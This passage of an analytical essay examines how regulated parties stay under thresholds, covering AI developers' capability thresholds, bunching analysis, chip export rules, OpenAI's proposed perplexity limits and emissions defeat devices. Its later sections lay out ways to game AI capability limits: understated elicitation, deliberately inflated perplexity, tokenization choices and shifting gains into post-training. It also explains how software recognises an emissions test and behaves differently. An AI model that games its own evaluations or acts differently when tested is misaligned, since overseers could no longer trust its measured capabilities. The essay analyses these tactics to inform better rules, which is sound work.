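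Astra then tested the rule that halts development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. OpenAI could argue that setting those requirements counted as specifying the safeguards, and that being unable to rule out Critical capability didn't mean the model had crossed the threshold. Still, the company was deciding what the rule required while the rule was delaying its most important project. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way on August 18, after the announcement about Astra. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its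 new practices.

Anthropic's release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 is the best-known example of a developer accepting a costly obligation, but the company had made that obligation somewhat lighter just before the model triggered it. The revised security standard no longer covered theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights. Such insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop, so Anthropic may have been unable to meet the old standard in time.

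The larger change came in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces, includes a later remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

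This reasoning may be right, but a company that simply wanted to keep going would say the same thing. One test is whether the company supports rules that would also stop its rivals. Both companies say they do. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In November OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, though InfoCom notes that they left open how this would be enforced. Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. However, supporting a principle commits a company to little, and Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress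 would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Softer consequences also give a company less reason to hide that it has crossed a threshold, because it no longer has to stop when it does. This makes its declarations more believable, but they also do less to protect people.

### Why declarations reveal little about motive

Suppose two developers have each declared four threshold crossings, but one had four models above its thresholds and the other had nine. Their public records look the same because the second developer's five undeclared crossings don't appear in them. Collecting more declarations doesn't solve this unless someone also knows how many there should have been.

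Motives are just as hard to judge in the public cases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with his own list, which included the delay to Mythos, heavy filtering of biology requests and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive and doubts that any was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. A critic can suggest an ulterior motive for any safety measure, so examples can't refute the theory that every good act is a tactic. Examples also can't refute the opposite theory, that every loosened rule was a sincere response to rivals.

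Past conduct may also be a poor guide to future conduct because the incentives have grown. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates Anthropic employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost them about $2.3 billion. Legal experts told NPR that market pressure could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company's growth, may offer some protection because it can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

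### Comparing developers with outsiders

Tests of the same model by outsiders would provide better evidence. The closest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. It concerns Anthropic's AI research threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

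That range includes values above and below a doubling, so Anthropic could have defended a decision either way. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner reports that Anthropic had warned in an earlier version of its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the declaration, Anthropic still placed that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

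Anthropic seems to have decided a close call against itself, though perhaps late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, which would make its declaration late. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to disclose important facts, and some investors may have liked hearing that its models were speeding up its research.

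METR's figure is not fully independent because it rests on scores that Anthropic supplied from its own capability index. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

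Access to unreleased models still mattered. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included, and three of those had finished training between July and October. An outside tester limited to public models could therefore have agreed with a developer that it was still below its threshold on paper.

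A single gap between a developer's score and an outsider's doesn't show avoidance, since the outsider may simply be better at elicitation. It helps to measure the gap on two kinds of test:

(outsider's hazard score − developer's hazard score) − (outsider's coding score − developer's coding score)

If outsiders testing the developer's model score 8 points higher than the developer did on a hazard test and 7 points higher on a coding test, the difference between the gaps is 1, and the developer is probably just less skilled at testing. If the coding gap is only 1 point, the difference is 7, and the developer can evidently get good results from its model when it wants them. That still wouldn't settle whether anyone intended the low hazard score. The comparison would also need several models and scales of similar difficulty, and each developer releases only a few frontier models a year.

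Capabilities that users discover after release also help show whether a developer tested well, especially if users find them quickly. If a developer reports that a model can't write a certain kind of exploit and users get one within a week, using tools that existed during testing, the tests were probably weak. A discovery a year later may only reflect better tools. This evidence is scarcest in biology, where safeguards block most users from trying and public testing would be dangerous.

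Vetted outsiders could do the searching instead. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 that its internal methods for breaking its chemical and biological weapons filters should match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the standard and the deadline in advance. A developer could make the same comparison for elicitation, with outsiders trying to bring out capabilities that its own staff had missed.

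Some of the most useful evidence may already exist inside the companies. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. If the company also kept dated test plans and logs, an outside reviewer could check whether a team had fixed its computing budget and stopping date before it saw the first scores. The reviewer could also see how long the company had known about a high result before it declared that a model had crossed the threshold.

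## Redesigning or splitting activity to stay under a limit

A firm can also stay below a threshold by changing the activity that the threshold measures. Suppose labour law places new duties on companies with 50 or more employees, and a company has 55. It could dismiss six employees, split into two companies of 28 and 27 employees under the same owner, or keep all 55 and tell the government that it has 49.

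A company that dismisses six people to get under a staff limit has made a real reduction. Dividing the company in two is structuring, which means splitting or reshaping an activity so that each part stays under a threshold. Both new companies report their size truthfully, but the same people do the same work as before. Falsely declaring 49 employees is misreporting, which an inspector can expose by counting the staff. An inspector would find nothing false at the divided company, so a government that wants to stop structuring has to write its rule differently. Whether it should worry about real reductions depends on the rule's purpose, since pollution limits are meant to cause reductions but labour laws aren't meant to keep companies small.

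Firms can redesign products as well as reorganize companies. Sallee and Slemrod (2010) report in *Car Notches* that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. In Indonesia, where motorcycles had a tax advantage over cars, manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers.

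Similarly, an AI developer facing a capability threshold can train a less capable model, split a dangerous ability among several models and tools that each stay under the threshold, or report a score that understates the model's ability.

### How economists measure bunching

Economists test whether firms respond to a threshold by counting how many report each value and comparing the counts with a smooth curve. They fit the curve to values well away from the threshold, where the rule shouldn't matter, and extend it across the values near the threshold. The excess is the observed count minus the predicted count.

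Suppose the curve predicts 400 companies with 48 or 49 employees but there are actually 560, an excess of 160, or 40% of the prediction. If those extra companies would otherwise have had between 50 and 55 employees, there should be about 160 fewer companies in that range than predicted. A matching shortfall above the limit is better evidence that companies are staying under it than the excess alone.

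The estimate will be wrong if companies with 60 employees also shrink to avoid the duties and the economist uses them to fit the curve. People also like round numbers, so a pile-up may have nothing to do with the law. One check is to look for similar pile-ups at values where no rule applies. Another is to wait until a government introduces or moves a threshold and see whether the reported values shift in response.

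Even convincing evidence of bunching below a threshold doesn't show how firms got there, because they could have actually reduced their activity, split it up or misreported it. Frontier AI developers also release too few models for bunching analysis to work well, and random error in hazard scores would spread out the results even if every developer aimed for the same score.

### Cars just over a fuel-economy line

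The US Gas Guzzler Tax applies to new cars with low fuel economy and rises in steps. Under the schedule that Sallee and Slemrod studied, the tax was $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. The ratings come from a test in which the manufacturer runs the car through set city and highway courses on a kind of treadmill. In 2008 the tax covered 77 of 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission, mostly in expensive, high-performance cars.

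Sallee and Slemrod found a statistically significant surplus of vehicles just on the lower-tax side of the tax steps. Models with higher sales were more likely to be there, which makes sense if a manufacturer pays for a redesign once but saves the tax on every car. The bunching was also greater where the tax step was larger. Manufacturers also responded to fuel-economy labels, which involve no tax. The labels show whole numbers, so a car that achieves 29.49 miles per gallon on the highway gets a 29 and one that achieves 29.50 gets a 30, and ratings bunched just above the rounding points.

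Canada provided a cleaner test in March 2007, when it apparently surprised the industry by introducing rebates for efficient vehicles and a tax on inefficient ones. Manufacturers had already designed and tested their 2007 models but could still change the 2008 and 2009 models. They modified vehicles that were close to the new thresholds.

Most of the reduction in fuel use appears real, at least on the official test, and the cars did burn slightly less fuel. But the tax saving was far out of proportion to the fuel saved. Over 150,000 miles, going from 14.4 to 14.5 miles per gallon saves about 72 gallons, so a $900 tax saving comes to about $12.50 a gallon. Sallee and Slemrod, who published the final version of their paper in 2012, calculated that these small adjustments reduced welfare.

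In Japan, carmakers' response to a fuel-economy rule probably increased fuel use. The rule sets a target for each weight class, and the target falls in steps as cars get heavier, so a car just short of the next class can qualify for an easier target by gaining a few kilograms. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) estimated from the bunching of vehicle weights at the class thresholds that manufacturers had responded by making 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. A rough calculation, based largely on the extra deaths, put the cost of the added weight to Japan at about $1 billion a year. The journal version (Ito and Sallee 2018) also concluded that the regulation had made vehicles heavier.

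The weight classes gave heavier cars easier targets to even out the cost of compliance, since a large car has to change much more than a small one to meet the same target. Ito and Sallee simulated the alternatives and found that the weight-based rule did better than a single target for every car, although the distortion in weight offset part of the gain. A single target would even out the costs without rewarding weight if makers of efficient cars could sell their surplus to others. AI rules that set lighter duties for smaller models or smaller companies would have a similar justification, but developers could respond by reducing size instead of danger.

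### Smaller companies or smaller declarations

French companies with 50 or more employees must follow many additional labour laws, including requirements to have a works council and share profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, in which the number of firms drops sharply at 50 employees. They estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP because French wages don't fall easily, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

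Estimates like these assume that firms report their headcount accurately. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu compared different records and concluded that much of the drop above 49 employees comes from under-reporting. The drop is sharp in the headcounts that firms declare on their tax returns, but much weaker in those that the authorities calculate from individual workers' payroll records.

If they are right, the economic damage is smaller than it looked, because the missing employees are in fact working, but the laws protect fewer people than they should. The payroll records don't fully settle the dispute, because the legal headcount has its own rules for part-time and temporary workers. A payroll count that treats these workers differently could blur a real cluster of firms at 49 employees. Some firms probably did stop hiring, while others underreported their headcount. Someone designing a threshold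 could use an independent source of data to distinguish the two responses, which isn't possible from the firms' own declarations.

The evidence that organisations change their actual activity is clearer for banks. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and a further set at $50 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) compares banks' behaviour near these thresholds before and after the Act. Banks just below them slowed their growth and charged higher interest on loans, so borrowers paid for some of the avoidance. Large banks can also shrink their balance sheets briefly when a threshold applies at the end of the year. In 2018 Congress raised the main thresholds, which removed the incentive for banks near the old ones and created a new one for larger banks.

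### Laws that ask why someone stayed below the line

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. Someone with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000. If the bank knows that all three come from the same person on the same day, it has to add them together. But the customer can use three banks, or come back on three different days.

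In 1986, Congress made it a crime to structure cash transactions to evade the report that banks must file on those over $10,000. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day can legally deposit that amount three days in a row, but its owner can't split $27,000 into three deposits to avoid the report. The ban applies even if the owner earned the money honestly.

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it was illegal to split the payment to avoid a report, not just that he was trying to avoid one. The majority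 pointed out that people can have innocent reasons for avoiding a report, such as a fear of burglars or a wish to hide money from a former spouse.

Congress changed the law later that year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime, only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement. This makes the ban much easier to enforce, but the ban can also apply to people who have committed no other crime. After complaints that the tax authorities had seized money from small businesses with legal incomes, Congress restricted such seizures in 2019 to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

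US merger law requires companies to notify the government before completing a deal above a certain size, and then wait while it considers whether the deal would harm competition. Under one rule, officials disregard any transaction or "device" that the parties use to avoid this obligation and apply the law to the substance of the deal, so the parties must still file any notification that would have been required without the device.

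In 2016 Canon bought Toshiba's medical equipment business in two stages. According to the US Justice Department, a company created for the deal acquired the voting shares for about $900, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options to acquire the rest later, so on paper Canon didn't yet control the business. The department called this a scheme to avoid the notification rules, and in 2019 the two companies agreed to pay $2.5 million each to settle the case. Together, the payments were less than 0.1% of the purchase price.

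Both laws depend on showing that the purpose was to stay below the threshold, which is easiest when the structure would make no sense otherwise. Few people would visit a dozen banks to pay one debt unless they were avoiding a threshold. An AI developer that divided a model into odd parts just before a test might be equally easy to catch. But a developer that divided its model for speed or cost would have a good defence, even if it was also glad to stay below the threshold.

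### The Nvidia A800

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once. One was on processing performance, which the department calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second (in trillions) by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set at 4,800. The other was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which it set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI models, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was

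312 × 16 = 4,992

Its data links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the A100 met both conditions and needed a licence.

Within about a month, Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers called the A800, which had the same processing performance but links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said that the chip met the government's test and that buyers couldn't reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nobody had misreported anything. The slower links made it harder to use thousands of chips together, which the rule was partly meant to prevent, but the chip kept most of its value. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a similar version of a newer chip.

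In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on link speed, so that 4,800 points of processing performance alone were enough to require a licence. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area. Without it, a manufacturer could have made smaller chips that each stayed under 4,800 and sold customers more of them.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
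|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not restricted | Not restricted |

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under the 2,400 points at which a stricter density limit would have applied. Its fast links and large memory suited it to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. This was the second time Nvidia had built a product to fit the published limits and the government had then restricted it.

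The department had a plausible reason for measuring link speed, since training a large model requires many chips to work together. Its mistake was to restrict only chips that exceeded limits on both link speed and processing performance. Nvidia could therefore escape the rule with the A800 by giving up a little of whichever quality its customers valued less. The 2023 rule was better because it relied on processing performance, which is close to what buyers pay for, so lowering it makes a chip less useful for training.

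### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for common limits based on perplexity and other measures. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

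To measure how well a model predicts text, a tester gives it a passage it hasn't seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. Lower scores are better, so a developer that wanted to stay on the permitted side of a limit would need to keep its score up.

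The table gives the values in OpenAI's essay. The percentages are converted from these values, assuming natural logarithms, and show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
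| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cyber security and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further advances that OpenAI can't yet identify |

Pachocki argues for the measure because these abilities emerged as perplexity fell, although nobody knew beforehand which would appear at which value. Ordinary benchmarks go out of date as models improve, and a test can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. A limit on perplexity could apply before anyone has discovered what a new model can do. Developers have also spent years trying to lower perplexity, so they have a commercial reason to keep lowering it that they don't have with a hazard score.

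On November 30, OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to be about how well developers can monitor their models. It calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and accepts that applying the standards will require some judgement.

### Ways around a perplexity limit

The score depends on both the test text and the training text, and other laboratories generally test on data other than OpenAI's internal code and train on different mixtures of text. Pachocki concedes in a footnote that GPT-2's and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general abilities because of what they were trained on. A developer could therefore stay on the permitted side of a limit by training less on the kind of text in the test and more on everything else. It could also engage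 in structuring in the ordinary sense by building separate models for separate fields, each excellent at its own work but poor at predicting the shared test text.

A shared test set would help and seems feasible. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. This score is directly comparable to OpenAI's because both companies tokenize text in the same way.

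Other companies divide it differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 200 (the sum in the formula, before dividing by N). If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their scores are

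200 / 250 = 0.80 and 200 / 320 ≈ 0.63

Only the second model has crossed a limit of 0.70. A developer could exploit this by switching to longer tokens, which would raise its score without making the model worse at predicting text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which divides the loss by the length of the text. Both models would then score about 0.29. When Davidmanheim criticized OpenAI staff, they replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. He still objected that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a common rule must change to be fair to them.

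A developer could also deliberately make a model's score worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite if the test contains one. Anyone would notice that, but a subtler version might work. If a developer added 60 to the loss on one token in a thousand, the average would rise by 0.06, and a model that should score 0.68 would score 0.74. The difference is three-quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An outsider who saw only the average wouldn't find the damage, but an auditor who could see the loss on each token probably would, because nearly all of it would be in a few places.

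Such damage could conceal larger differences in ability as models improve. Pachocki notes that no model can reach zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the minimum is. Near that minimum, small reductions in perplexity would correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a distortion of 0.06 would conceal more than it does now.

A company could get around the limit most easily, and without trickery, by stopping just short of it in pretraining and putting all its effort into later training. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. In the later stages, known as post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length before it answers. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering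 its perplexity. Nvidia similarly slowed the A800's links but kept its processing power.

thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. In his view, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If he is right, a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period, and the graph may not correct for that. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict developers more now than it would have then.

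Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. They think this researcher could probably build still more capable systems under the same limit. They also worry that companies would accumulate unused research if the limit stopped them from training better models but not from discovering how to. A company that later broke the rule, or a rival that stole the research, could then advance very quickly.

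They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. A temporary limit would give more time, and companies could extend the rule to post-training or correct weaknesses as they found them. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more pessimistic. He thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity without much reducing the abilities that matter, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use. Davidmanheim thinks most alternative measures would be easier to game than the perplexity of a pretrained model, though he agrees that a rule limited to pretraining is not enough.

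Merger law ignores devices used for avoidance. A similar rule could deal with the missing letter Z, since no company would want a model like that for any other reason. It would do little about post-training, which companies would pursue even without a limit. Larsen and colleagues expect trouble with less obvious cases, such as dividing text into tokens in an unusual way or training the model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors could inspect the training data and code, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. If they found that a change raised perplexity but also made the model cheaper to run, they would still have to decide whether the company was entitled to make it.

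## Vehicles that behave differently when tested for emissions

Since the 1970s, regulators of vehicle emissions have had to decide which design choices to allow manufacturers. Engine software constantly adjusts a vehicle's pollution controls. Manufacturers sometimes have a good reason to let it weaken them, such as preventing engine damage, but sometimes they do so only because the official test doesn't cover the conditions in which emissions will rise.

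### How software recognises a test

In the laboratory, a technician drives the car on rollers while equipment collects the exhaust. US regulations specify how fast the car must go at each moment of the main test, which lasts 1,874 seconds (about half an hour). Every car follows the same speed schedule, so the results are comparable. But the manufacturer, which runs most of these tests itself, therefore knows the exact conditions in which its car's emissions have to be low.

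A defeat device detects when a car is being tested and changes how its pollution controls work. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published pattern. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen in 2015, it listed steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals that the company's software used. If the signals matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. Otherwise, it switched to a road setting that reduced them.

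Manufacturers may vary a vehicle's emission controls if they disclose how. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, describes when this is prohibited. A design feature that makes the controls less effective in normal driving is a defeat device unless the standard tests already substantially cover the conditions in which it operates, it is needed to prevent damage or an accident, it operates only while the engine starts, or the vehicle is an ambulance or similar. The EPA accepts that some defeat devices result from poor design, so it can prohibit one without proving that anyone meant to cheat, whereas prosecutors in cash structuring cases must prove intent.

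The temptation to cheat on emissions tests is strongest with diesel engines, which typically run more efficiently in conditions that produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx), the gases that help form smog. The equipment that removes NOx also has running costs. One kind, a lean-NOx trap, stores the gas and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Another injects a urea solution into the exhaust, and the owner eventually has to refill the solution.

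### Truck engines in 1998

In October 1998, seven companies with 95% of the US market for heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to settle charges that they had used defeat devices. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) put the number of engines at about 1.3 million. The engines met the limits in a 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the permitted NOx on the highway. Their excess NOx emissions in 1998 alone were more than 1.3 million tons, or 6% of that year's NOx from cars, trucks and industry.

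During the EPA's 1998 dispute with truck engine makers, Margo Oge, who ran the agency's office for mobile sources, explained that the engine's computer sensed timing, speed and temperature, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015). The EPA had discovered the problem the year before, when it tested one company's engine.

The companies agreed to spend over $1 billion, but only $83.4 million was a civil penalty. More than $850 million was for cleaner new engines, rebuilding old ones, recalling pickup trucks and new testing. Many of the older engines would become cleaner only when their owners had them rebuilt, so they could keep polluting for years.

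The case also changed how the EPA tests heavy vehicles. The agency set emissions limits for driving on the road and required manufacturers to check compliance by fitting portable instruments to privately owned trucks. These changes were fully in force by 2007, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Demonstrates Effective Controls for Its On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance Program* (2019). The road limits apply only within a set range of engine speed and load, only after 30 seconds in that range, and not at some temperatures and altitudes. But the truck follows no fixed driving pattern, so its software has much less to recognise a test by.

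### Three diesel cars in California

The investigation that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. After measurements in Europe found high NOx emissions on the road, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to test diesels sold in the US, where the limits were stricter. It planned to use the results to persuade European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

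West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to the testers' slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The testers had planned to work near the university and in Florida, but found suitable cars in southern California. This helped because the state's Air Resources Board had a laboratory there that could run the official test on the same cars.

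In spring 2013 the team drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW on five routes, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014).

| Car | NOx control | Laboratory result (limit about 0.044 g/km) | On the road |
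|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | Lean-NOx trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | Urea | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

On its worst route, the Jetta emitted roughly 70 times as much NOx per kilometre as it had in the laboratory. The official test includes a cold start, so the cars should have been cleaner on the road, where their engines were warm. The team had found no fault codes in any of the cars, and a broken part could hardly explain why the Jetta passed so easily in the laboratory. A general failure of diesel technology was also an unlikely explanation, because the BMW mostly met the limit.

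Thompson and colleagues identified the cars only by letters, confined their conclusions to the three vehicles, and didn't accuse anyone of cheating. Getting an explanation from Volkswagen then took more than a year. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the California regulator retested cars after the repair and still found high emissions. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the original testers, credits the regulator with having "carried the torch". California and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the results, and on September 3, 2015 the company's engineers admitted using a defeat device.

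The EPA issued its first notice of violation on September 18. It covered about 482,000 cars, according to Associated Press' *EPA says VW intentionally violates clean air standards* (2015), and the EPA alleged that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. A second notice in November covered larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final total of about 590,000 US vehicles. The software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

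### Why the 1998 settlements didn't prevent it

An internal inquiry at Volkswagen found that the company had decided to cheat more than ten years before December 2015, which was probably a few years after the truck settlements. It started selling the cars in the US with the 2009 models. By then the EPA had on-road tests for truck engines, but it still relied on laboratory tests for cars.

The agency gave its auditors three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a very small share of US cars and didn't seem to need special attention. Volkswagen hadn't disclosed the software. The agency also used only standard test cycles, which the software could recognise. Since the 1970s it had gone from one standard cycle to five, adding aggressive driving, cold weather and air conditioning use. This made the tests more realistic, but each new cycle was as predictable as the first.

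After finding defeat devices at Ford and Honda, the EPA wrote to manufacturers in 1998 and required them to disclose and justify every feature that altered the emission controls. This rule helps when a company is unsure what the law allows, but it has a similar weakness because it does little to stop a company that has already decided to lie.

Experts outside the agency told the auditors that they had expected reputational damage and the prospect of US penalties to be enough to deter cheating. In the cost model described earlier, that amounts to relying on a large F while q, the chance of detection, stays small, but F hadn't been very large either.

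| Case | Vehicles or engines | Penalty | Penalty for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 1974 | About 25,000 | $120,000 | About $5 |
| Truck engines, 1998 | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | About $64 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | 590,000 | $4.3 billion | About $7,300 |

The 1998 figure would be around $800 if it included all the companies' required spending, though much of that went toward engines they could sell. The 2017 total combines a $2.8 billion criminal penalty with $1.5 billion in civil penalties, some of it for customs fraud, and leaves out the larger cost of compensating owners. Even after 1998, penalties for other violations could be small. Caterpillar, one of the seven engine makers, agreed in 2011 to pay $2.55 million, or about $4 an engine, over allegations that it had shipped more than 590,000 engines without the correct controls, according to EPA's *Caterpillar Inc. Clean Air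 Act Settlement* (2011).

A week after the first Volkswagen notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle in any conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet. It now varies the standard test cycles, runs new ones and measures emissions on the road with portable instruments. This testing led the EPA to issue a notice in January 2017 alleging a defeat device in Fiat Chrysler's diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The change raised q in a way that running the standard cycles more often couldn't, because engineers can't write software to recognise a test they haven't seen.

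### Lawful ways to get a better result

A manufacturer can also improve its result by preparing the car for the test instead of programming it to recognise one. Until 2017, European cars were tested on the New European Driving Cycle, which had gentle acceleration and generous tolerances. The laboratory could be as warm as 30°C, which reduces friction in the engine. The manufacturer could start with a fully charged battery, so the engine used less fuel to recharge it, and could declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the measured one.

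The car burned less fuel in the test because the test was easier than ordinary driving, which required no software that behaved differently on the road. A regulator that repeated the test under the same rules would have got much the same number. The rules permit tolerances, and anyone who reads them can estimate the effect, whereas a manufacturer that uses a defeat device conceals a difference in how the car works.

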